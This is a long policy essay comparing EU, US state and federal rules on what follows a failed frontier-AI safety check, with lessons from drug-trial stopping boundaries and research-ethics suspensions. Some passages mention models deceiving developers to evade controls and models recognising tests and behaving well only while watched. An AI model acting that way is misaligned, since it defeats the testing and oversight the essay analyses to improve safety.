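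No company has to follow this rule yet, though it is the EU's most demanding rule about failed checks. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave businesses more time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the technical standards that will show companies how to comply. A duty to correct a fault immediately is hard to enforce before anyone has agreed what counts as a fault.

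### California's SB 53

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds and applies safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

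The law sets no threshold of its own and doesn't require a company to stop at any particular result. A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months, so the state learns of some bad results even if the company never releases the model.

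Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A failed check will seldom count as one. Most of the definition concerns actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it. This exception spares developers from filing a report every time such a test finds deception, but it also means they needn't tell the state about a very worrying test result within 15 days.

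Employees who work on these risks can also report a failed check without a manager's approval, although nobody who receives the report has to stop the work. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports of serious danger or violations of the law, send the reporting employee monthly updates, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. Developers may not punish these employees for going to the Attorney General or federal authorities.

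The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Even the penalties for several violations might cost a company less than an expensive delay.

### Enforcing a framework that leaves gaps

California's law makes companies' voluntary promises legally binding, so its effect depends on what each company promised. Suppose two companies each find that a model can help novices make a biological weapon. The first has promised in its framework not to release such a model until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards, while the second has written only that it "may consider" a delay. If both release the model the next day, the first has broken the law, but the second has complied as long as it considered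 a delay.

This matters because most developers, according to SaferAI's comparison, use wording like the second company's. A regulator could penalise Anthropic for failing to publish a Risk Report that its policy requires, but would struggle to penalise it for continuing after "strongly" considering a pause. Whether California could enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level may depend on whether the older *Preparedness Framework*, which contains that promise, counts as part of OpenAI's framework under the law.

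The law may discourage firm promises, since each one is another commitment a company could violate. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to replace "will" with "may". If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The text appears to allow a company to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and publish its explanation afterwards.

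There is still a reasonable case for the law. California's legislature presented it mainly as a way to create transparency, and wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable and change quickly, so a pass mark written into a statute could soon be wrong. A company must address thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and it may not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. Because the frameworks are public, customers and journalists can see which companies have made weak promises. But publicity alone doesn't make a company act on a bad result, and the law leaves the response to be set in the company's framework.

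### New York's RAISE Act

New York briefly had a stricter rule. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour.

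Hochul had signed the law on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed both the ban and a requirement for an annual independent audit. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

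The original ban would have made it illegal to release some models after a bad result, even if the developer's framework allowed it. It would also have been hard to apply, because a developer with an ambiguous test score would have had to guess what a court would later call "unreasonable", and the state might have had to prove its case after the release. A clearer definition or an approval process could have dealt with this, but the lawmakers instead brought the law close to California's.

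The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, as California does, and has the same gaps. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the law. The office may consider requiring more reporting, including on what happens after an incident, so developers might eventually have to explain how they responded.

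Under the one remaining ban, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its names, addresses and owners and paid a share of the regulator's costs. A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois kept the kind of audit that New York dropped. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe Illinois as the first state to make AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028.

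The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects the auditor's independence. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority.

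If the auditor finds a material deviation from the developer's framework, such as skipping a required test, the audit report must describe and explain it and include any recommendations for improvement. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

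The audit rules don't require the developer to do anything further, such as accepting the recommendations, running the missing test or holding the model back. But the developer faces another audit a year later, when the auditor can report that nothing has changed. The Attorney General can also take the developer to court. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

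An audit of this kind can catch a company that ignores its own rules but not one whose rules are weak, because the auditor checks only whether the company did what the law and its framework require. A developer that promised only to consider a pause would probably pass if it had minutes of a meeting where it considered one.

### The federal government's own use of AI

US federal agencies have a more complete rule for the AI systems they use themselves. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued it in 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect the public. Agencies using such systems must follow minimum practices, such as monitoring the systems and letting people appeal decisions made with them.

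If a high-impact system doesn't perform at an appropriate level, OMB requires the agency to have a plan to discontinue its use until the agency has fixed the problem. If the agency can't properly reduce the risk, it "must cease the use of the AI". Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* summarises this as a duty to stop or pause any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements.

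The memorandum also lets each agency's Chief AI Officer waive one or more of the minimum practices. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that the agency must publish each waiver and its justification, keep a central record of the waiver and report it to OMB.

This is a better way to handle exceptions than vague wording such as "as appropriate", because a named official has to decide, and outsiders can see what the official allowed and why. If an agency waives the same practice repeatedly, OMB can see the pattern and ask whether the practice or the agency is at fault. The main weakness is that the official works for the agency that wants to use the system, and so may be under pressure to agree. The rule also doesn't prevent the developer from selling a faulty system to a hospital or a bank after an agency stops using it.

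### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises from companies that build frontier models. Several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

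The companies' deadline for hiring their auditors is therefore a month before the standards are due. Neither deadline concerns what a company must do if its auditor finds a serious problem. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but not a fine under the Accord.

Members of Congress have proposed going much further. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

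- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Its regulator could block a model but might have to decide case by case what is too dangerous.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

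A power to block a model and a requirement for approval differ most clearly when a test is inconclusive. If the government can only block a model, the company can release it unless officials act in time. If the law requires approval, the company must wait until officials are satisfied, as with a new drug. Requiring approval protects the public better when the evidence is poor, but it also means that mistakes and staff shortages at the regulator do more harm, because they could delay a harmless and useful model for months.

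Government officials would also have to rely on the same unreliable tests as the companies, but they have the advantage of not needing the model to sell. They may still face pressure to help domestic companies stay ahead of foreign rivals, so any power to block a model needs a written trigger, just as a company's policy does.

The table compares these rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Does it apply now? | What must follow a bad result | Who decides | Maximum penalty |
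|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Halt, repair and full reassessment; no deadline for repair | Developer | Fines under the AI Act if the company also breaks the Act |
| European Commission's powers | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | New safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall, if the Commission requests it | Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
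| EU duty for high-risk systems | No; starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Immediate repair, withdrawal, disabling or recall; report if the system endangers people | Provider, with national authorities enforcing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Whatever the developer's framework promises; summary of results at release; incident reports within 15 days | Developer | $1 million per violation |
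| New York RAISE Act | No; starts 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No; starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in New York; published audit findings, but no duty to repair | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Stop using the system until it complies, or publish a waiver | Agency; its Chief AI Officer grants waivers | No fine |
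| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No consequence attached to the announced deadlines | Companies | No fine |
| FRONTIER Act | No; proposal | Government could block the model | New federal regulator | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | No; proposal | No release without government approval | New federal regulator | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | No; discussion draft | Government could block the model or limit the growth of capabilities | New federal regulator | Not law; would add liability to third parties |

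## Deciding in advance what counts as failure, with the example of drug trials

Most company policies and laws on AI leave someone to decide, once a result is in, whether it was bad enough to matter. Drug trials faced the same problem and dealt with much of it by setting numerical limits before the trial starts. A large trial usually has such limits, called stopping boundaries, and should stop if the data reach them. Researchers check the data against these limits at a few planned points during the trial, called interim looks.

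Researchers check a drug trial's results early to protect the patients. In a trial of the HIV drug AZT in France and the United States, investigators planned to study 636 pairs of mothers and infants. After 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The University of Washington's course slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023) use this trial to introduce the difficulty of deciding whether to stop early. Continuing would leave more infants unprotected if the drug worked, but a difference halfway through a trial can also be due to chance.

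### Why repeated looks need stricter limits

Statisticians measure such a difference with a z-score, which is the size of the difference divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. In a trial with one analysis at the end, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction normally counts as significant, because a useless drug would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. The AZT trial's z-score was 4.03.

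The 5% chance of a false alarm, or finding an effect that does not exist, holds only if researchers look at the data once. Each extra look is another opportunity for random variation to cross the limit. If researchers use the 1.96 limit at two evenly spaced looks, the chance of a false alarm rises to 8.3%. It is about 14% with five looks and about 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

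Early data are also unstable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect, with a 30% chance of success in both groups. With 143 patients in each group, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, a significant difference by the usual test. The same gap of 16 patients would not have been significant at the end of the full trial.

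The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the probability of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. The two best-known ways of doing this carry the names of the statisticians who proposed them. For five evenly spaced looks, the limits are:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
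| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's limit is the same at every look, while the O'Brien-Fleming limit starts very high and falls as data accumulate. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the O'Brien-Fleming limit at look k as 2.04 × √(5/k), so the first limit is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56.

Pocock's boundary, which Pocock himself recommends against using, makes it easier to stop a trial early but harder to pass at the end. A final score of 2.2 would pass in a trial with no interim looks, and also under O'Brien-Fleming, but it fails under Pocock. A trial using Pocock's boundary needs more patients to make up for this. In the University of Washington's example with four looks, a trial that needs 165 patients per group without interim looks needs 168 with O'Brien-Fleming-type limits and about 195 with Pocock-type ones.

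Both methods assume evenly spaced looks, which committees seldom manage because they meet when their members are free. DeMets and Lan's solution treats the 5% as a budget and fixes in advance how fast the trial may spend it, so the timing of the looks can stay flexible. If a look comes early, the trial has spent little of the budget and the limit is high. A committee could try to abuse this by scheduling extra looks when the results come close to the limit. According to DeMets and Lan, that doubles the probability of a false alarm in the worst case, but with the most common spending plans the increase is no larger than could reasonably happen by accident.

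### Easier to stop for harm

The limits for stopping a trial early often require less proof of harm than of benefit. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes this as usually appropriate. The limits differ because stopping a good drug too soon delays it, while continuing with a bad one injures volunteers.

A COVID-19 trial in Lagos set lower limits for harm than for benefit at the first two of its three looks at the data. Its protocol, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, set the limits for harm at 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36, and the limits for benefit at 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36. A score of 3 at the first look would therefore have crossed the limit if the patients on the drug were doing worse, but not if they were doing better. According to the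 protocol, the harm limits were lower because the trial did not aim to prove harm definitively.

The simplest stopping rule of this kind is the "3+3" rule, which needs no z-scores. Many first trials of cancer drugs use it to find the highest tolerable dose. The protocol lists certain serious side effects in advance. Doctors then give a dose to three patients. If none of them has a listed side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of those three has a listed side effect. If two or more patients at one dose have a listed side effect, the doctors stop raising the dose and return to a lower one.

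Anyone can apply this rule, and two people with the same records will reach the same answer. But it is quite inaccurate, as any rule based on six patients must be. A dose that seriously harms half of all patients would still pass about 17% of the time, and one that seriously harms a tenth would trigger the stop about 9% of the time. Because the rule is clear, anyone can calculate these error rates before the trial starts.

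### Who acts when a trial crosses a boundary

A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts such as doctors and statisticians, usually reviews the interim results. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that the committee work under a written charter that includes the criteria for stopping early. Ideally, the charter should be agreed before the first patient enrols. The company or institute that sponsors the trial should generally not see results that compare the two groups. This stops the sponsor from adjusting the trial to suit a trend and lets the committee judge the evidence independently of the sponsor's interests.

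The committee can recommend continuing, changing, suspending or ending the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision. Sponsors almost always accept the recommendation, according to the University of Washington. The FDA strongly recommends a committee for trials where patients risk death or serious illness, though its rules require one only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent.

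The FDA can also impose a clinical hold without the sponsor's agreement. A hold delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, and too little information from the sponsor to assess the risk. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and the trial may resume only when the agency says so. A hold thus has a trigger, an action, someone in charge and a way to restart, and no frontier safety framework combines these four as clearly.

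The boundary doesn't bind the committee. DeMets and Lan write that these methods should not be "absolute" decision rules, and Ciolino and colleagues say interim results should generally guide a committee rather than bind it. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol, the score at the sixth look was 2.82, above the limit of 2.23. The committee still debated whether to continue, because stopping would leave it unclear whether the drug kept helping after several years. It then ended the trial almost a year early.

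Critics of binding rules for AI can fairly cite this practice, since medicine has had decades to refine its boundaries and still lets people overrule them. But those people are outsiders with no significant financial stake in the drug, and they have to justify any departure from a number they agreed to beforehand. Under the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, the chief executive has that discretion, often without a number set in advance.

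### The CAST trial

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats were associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so it seemed obvious that suppressing them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test this with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Belief in the drugs was so strong that some doctors thought it unethical to give patients a placebo, and the investigators planned to test only for benefit.

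The monitoring committee asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned to require, and added a boundary for harm. The members called this boundary "advisory" because they did not want it to bind them, and they did not expect it to play a role, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

The committee saw its first results in September 1988. In one group, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in the other. The members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. The University of Washington calculated a score of 3.43, past the limit of 3.22 that the committee's new monitoring plan implied. With only about 5% of the expected events recorded, the committee decided to stay blinded and meet again in six months.

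By April 1989 the count was 35 in the group taking the drugs and 13 in the placebo group. This time the committee knew which group was which. It checked whether someone had mislabelled the pills and whether the two groups had differed from the start, and found neither. It recommended dropping encainide and flecainide when about 15% of the expected events had been recorded. The sponsor heard the same day and the investigators the next, and the findings soon became public because so many patients outside the trial were taking the drugs. The final count for those two drugs was 63 deaths and cardiac arrests among patients taking them and 26 among those on placebo.

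Although the September decision looks bad in hindsight, DeMets and Friedman point out that reports from the clinics were late. A full count at the time would have shown 22 events against 10, which would not have crossed the boundary, so a committee that stopped the trial in September would have seen its evidence weaken within weeks. They conclude that a trial needs its committee and a fast supply of data in place before it begins. The University of Washington adds that committees should not blind themselves, because members who don't know which group is which rely on what they already believe.

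Moricizine stayed in the trial, which the investigators redesigned to require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. By April 1991, 12 patients on the drug and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during their first two weeks. This difference did not meet the requirement for stopping, and the committee let the trial continue. In July the count was 15 to 3, and the committee recommended stopping.

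CAST also shows the danger of measuring a substitute for the real outcome. All three drugs affected the heartbeat as their makers claimed, and doctors had taken that as evidence that the drugs would prevent deaths. AI developers also rely on a substitute when they use quiz questions to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. Fixing a boundary in advance does not help if it applies to the wrong measure, or if researchers switch the measure after seeing the data.

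### Trials that stopped early for benefit

Stopping drug trials early for benefit makes the published results exaggerate that benefit, on average. Suppose researchers check the results halfway through and stop if the drug seems to be doing extremely well, but otherwise finish the trial and average the two halves. When good luck in the first half leads them to stop, they report it with no later data to correct it. When the first half is unlucky, they continue, and the second half helps correct it.

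Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured how much trials that stop early for benefit exaggerate that benefit. They compared 91 such trials with 424 trials that had asked the same questions but had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the trials that didn't stop early found that a drug cut the risk by 20%, those that did would typically report a cut of about 43%.

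The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events. A formal stopping rule made no clear difference once the researchers took the number of events into account. A stopping rule limits how often a useless drug passes, but it doesn't correct the effect size that a trial reports when it stops.

The ratio of 0.71 probably overstates the problem, because removing every trial that stopped early on good results leaves too few good results in the comparison group. When Bassler and colleagues compared the shortened trials with all the trials, including the shortened ones, the ratio was 0.85. That figure understates the problem, because it partly compares the shortened trials with themselves. Either way, the bias is large enough to matter to a doctor choosing a treatment.

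An AI developer creates the same bias if it tests a model until it gets a good result and then publishes only that result. The model looks safer than it would if the developer published all the results.

### The arithmetic of testing until a pass

Suppose a company will tolerate a model that gives dangerous instructions in 1% of attempts to extract them. Its testers make 300 attempts, and the model passes if none succeeds. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 0.99 chance of resisting each attempt, so it passes with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives almost the same test size, 299 prompts without a failure for a 1% rate at the 5% standard.

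Suppose the company may run the test up to five times with fresh prompts and release the model after the first pass. The same model then has a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 22%, chance of passing at least once. This is higher than the 14% for five looks at a drug trial because each look includes all the earlier data, while each new AI test discards the earlier results. The company can honestly publish a clean test of 300 attempts, and readers who don't know it was allowed five tries will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

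The test also fails a model with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the company's tolerance, about 78% of the time. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to want a retest, since a failure is often weak evidence that the model is too dangerous. But retesting until a model passes also makes dangerous models more likely to pass. A larger test that allows a few failures works better, as the last column shows.

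| True failure rate | Passes one test of 300 with no failures | Passes at least one of five such tests | Passes one test of 2,000 with up to 12 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 72% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 1% | almost 0% |

The larger test is slightly stricter than the original on a model that fails 1% of the time and passes far more of the models that fail 0.5% of the time, but it needs nearly seven times as many attempts. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends fixing the acceptable chance of both errors before testing a system that the developer expects to fail about half as often as the limit allows. The closer a model is to the limit, the more attempts this takes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI systems that learn by trial and error, finds that about 45 runs without a failure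 are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but the number rises rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. That saves money, but each extension is another look at the results, so the developer needs to set stricter limits for it beforehand.

If a company wants five tries, it can make each one stricter, as Pocock did. If each test required about 460 attempts without a failure, a model that fails 1% of attempts would have less than a 5% chance of passing at least one of the five.

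Retesting after a repair is different, because the repaired model may be safer. But if the repair did nothing, the model is as likely to pass by chance as if the company had rerun the test without changing anything. And if the company reuses the old prompts, it may learn only that it has fixed the model's responses to those prompts. A follow-up rule that allows repairs should therefore require new prompts and make the company count and publish every test since the first failure.

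The looser boundaries for harm also apply to AI safety checks. A company could require 2,000 attempts before it releases a model but restrict access to one already in use after a few confirmed failures. It would sometimes restrict a harmless model, which has drawbacks, but it would not have to wait for conclusive proof while people were using a dangerous one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

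This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, as patients in a trial more or less are. Attempts on an AI model often aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 prompts run ten times each, and the model either always fails on a prompt or never does. The company has then effectively made only 30 attempts, and a model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass about 74% of the time. But running each prompt only once can miss occasional failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of a model's failure rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Testers therefore need many prompts as well as repeated runs, and should count prompts separately from runs.

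Independence is hard to check from outside. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) works out statistical guarantees for AI agents on multi-step tasks. It warns that these guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing an assumption can substantially change the result.

Models can also recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues found, whereas a patient's heart doesn't behave better because it is in a trial. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass 300 attempts or 300,000. More attempts reduce the error due to chance, but not the error due to this behaviour. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that strategy, so testers learn little from adding more. Conditions can also change after the test. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic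 AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a stricter statistical test cannot by itself protect against an attack that begins after testing ends.

Some harms are too rare to measure by counting. If a test of n attempts produces no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. To show that a model helps with a catastrophe less than once in 100,000 attempts, a company would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compared eight sets of safety tests with this kind of requirement. The sets were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

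Better attacks can provide more evidence than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a single failed attack is nine times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. If the unsafe model failed on 1 in 1,000 fixed prompts and the safe one on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. However, nobody knows a real red team's success rates against models whose safety is in doubt.

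Drug trials count events such as deaths or heart attacks, which doctors can usually recognise, but an AI developer may not know in advance every way its model could fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure for estimating the chance of meeting a type of failure that testers haven't seen. The procedure still needs a method for deciding whether an output is a failure and whether two failures are of the same type, and it assumes that inputs are independent.

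Capability thresholds are harder still, because many are defined in words rather than numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's High level, for example, if it "significantly" increases an existing danger, and no number defines "significantly". A company can choose a test and a pass mark to represent the definition, as Anthropic did in 2023 with its 50% success rate on a list of tasks, but someone then has to judge whether the test still matches the definition. Retesting also has the opposite effect here, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. A developer that repeats a capability test to find the model's best score is therefore being careful, but a developer that repeats it to get a score below the threshold is testing until the model passes.

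## Deciding who can stop the work, with the example of research ethics boards

A boundary set in advance can show that a check has failed, but someone still has to stop the work. In a drug trial, the monitoring committee recommends stopping and the sponsor decides. An institutional review board (IRB), or research ethics board, has more power than the committee. It has to approve most US studies on people before they start, and it can later withdraw its approval.

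Congress introduced the requirement in 1974 because of the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of Black men, some of them with syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease, and did not offer them penicillin after it became the standard treatment. About 2,300 boards now operate in the United States, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress.

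### What an ethics board can do

The federal regulation *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, published in the eCFR, lets a board suspend or end its approval of a study if researchers aren't following the board's requirements, or if the research "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects". The board must state its reasons and promptly report the decision to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the government department concerned. FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting* quotes a matching rule, 21 CFR 56.113, which covers studies of drugs and other products the agency regulates and requires the board to report to the FDA.

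The words "associated with" allow the board to act before anyone has shown that the study caused the harm. But the rule doesn't require the board to act, define "promptly", or specify how a suspended study restarts.

A research ethics board's authority is strong mainly because officials at its institution cannot overrule its refusal to approve a study. Marywood University's policy on suspensions cites the federal rule behind this, 45 CFR 46.112, which still lets officials reject research that the board has approved.

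Institutions often make it even easier to stop a study. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *113.1 Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025) lets a board's chair or the senior administrator responsible for research on people suspend a study, as the full board can at a meeting. At Marywood, the provost can do so in urgent situations. None of these officials can start a study without the board's approval.

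### What the regulator can do

An ethics board normally acts on one study at a time, but the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, can act on a whole institution. A university that wants federal money for research on people must first give the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules. If OHRP suspends or restricts the assurance, the research that depends on it must stop.

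According to GAO, the FDA itself can withhold approval of new studies that a board has reviewed, bar existing studies from enrolling new participants, and end studies when that wouldn't endanger the participants. It can also disqualify the board. These powers matter most when the board is part of the problem, as it was in both of the following cases.

### Johns Hopkins, 2001

In 2001 researchers at Johns Hopkins had healthy volunteers inhale a chemical called hexamethonium to study how the airways relax. The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers gave the chemical to more people before those symptoms had cleared and before telling the ethics board. The third volunteer, 24-year-old Ellen Roche, died.

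OHRP inspected Hopkins from 16 to 18 July and suspended its assurance the next day. In its letter, OHRP (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board had looked up published evidence, easily found online, that the chemical could damage the lungs. The supplier had labeled the chemical "for laboratory use only". The rules also required Hopkins's boards to discuss each new study individually at a full meeting, but they hadn't done this for most new studies. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

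The suspension covered all federally supported research on people at Hopkins and several affiliated institutions. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that this included 2,400 experiments involving 15,000 patients and volunteers. New enrolment had to stop, except in extraordinary cases that OHRP approved in advance. Taking a sick patient off an experimental treatment can also do harm, so people already in a study could continue, but only if that was in their best interests. News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* (2001) reported that Hopkins called the decision "unwarranted" and potentially devastating for its trials.

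The full suspension lasted three days. Hopkins sent a plan for repairs on 21 July, and on 22 July OHRP (2001) restored the assurance with conditions. Studies that qualified for a simplified review could restart if a board had properly approved them. Riskier studies could restart if a full board had approved them within the past year and the minutes showed an individual review and a vote. All other studies stayed suspended until a full board had reviewed them. Hopkins also had to send monthly progress reports.

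This was a sensible way to restart because it let studies that already had evidence of a proper review resume first. It was hard on researchers whose board hadn't kept minutes, since they couldn't show that their studies qualified.

OHRP had also missed a chance to act earlier. It wrote to Hopkins in October 2000 about weak reviews of continuing studies, and Hopkins replied that December. OHRP later admitted that Hopkins's reply and written procedures had not revealed that most new studies never got a full review. It learned this only after Roche's death, when it spent three days at Hopkins reading records, interviewing people and listening to tapes of meetings.

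### New York, 2021 to 2025

The New York State Psychiatric Institute was running a trial of L-DOPA, a Parkinson's drug, for depression in older adults. People on antidepressants weren't eligible, but the researchers took some of them off their medication and enrolled them anyway. Neither the plan the ethics board had approved nor the consent form included taking people off medication. One of these participants, who was receiving the placebo, died by suicide.

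The board heard of the death on 26 July 2021 and suspended enrolment about two weeks later. By late November it had suspended five of the lead researcher's studies. The federal oversight office, OHRP, did not visit until the end of that month. Over the next 18 months, audits found similar problems in other researchers' studies. For the L-DOPA trial, auditors checked 45 participants' files and could not confirm that 41 of those participants had been eligible.

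On 12 June 2023 the Institute paused all its research on people, whoever was paying for it. The regulator, OHRP, then made the halt compulsory for HHS-supported research in its *June 23, 2023* letter. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital* reports that 417 studies were halted. The Institute had to list every affected study, explain how it would care for participants whose studies had stopped, and tell them why. It also had to commission an outside review of its whole system for protecting participants.

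The restriction lasted more than 18 months, until 10 January 2025. By then the Institute had agreed to hand its studies to outside ethics boards, according to the HHS letter that lifted the restriction. Its own board could resume work only after an outside compliance body confirmed that the members were trained and knew the rules. Monitors would visit each study before it enrolled anyone, then after the first participant, after the third, and six months after the first. If the compliance body had concerns after one of the later visits, it would ask the researcher to immediately stop enrolling participants.

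Those staged visits are worth copying because they test whether a repair has worked while only a few people are exposed to the risk. An AI developer could similarly restore a model to a small group of users and check the new safeguard before each expansion.

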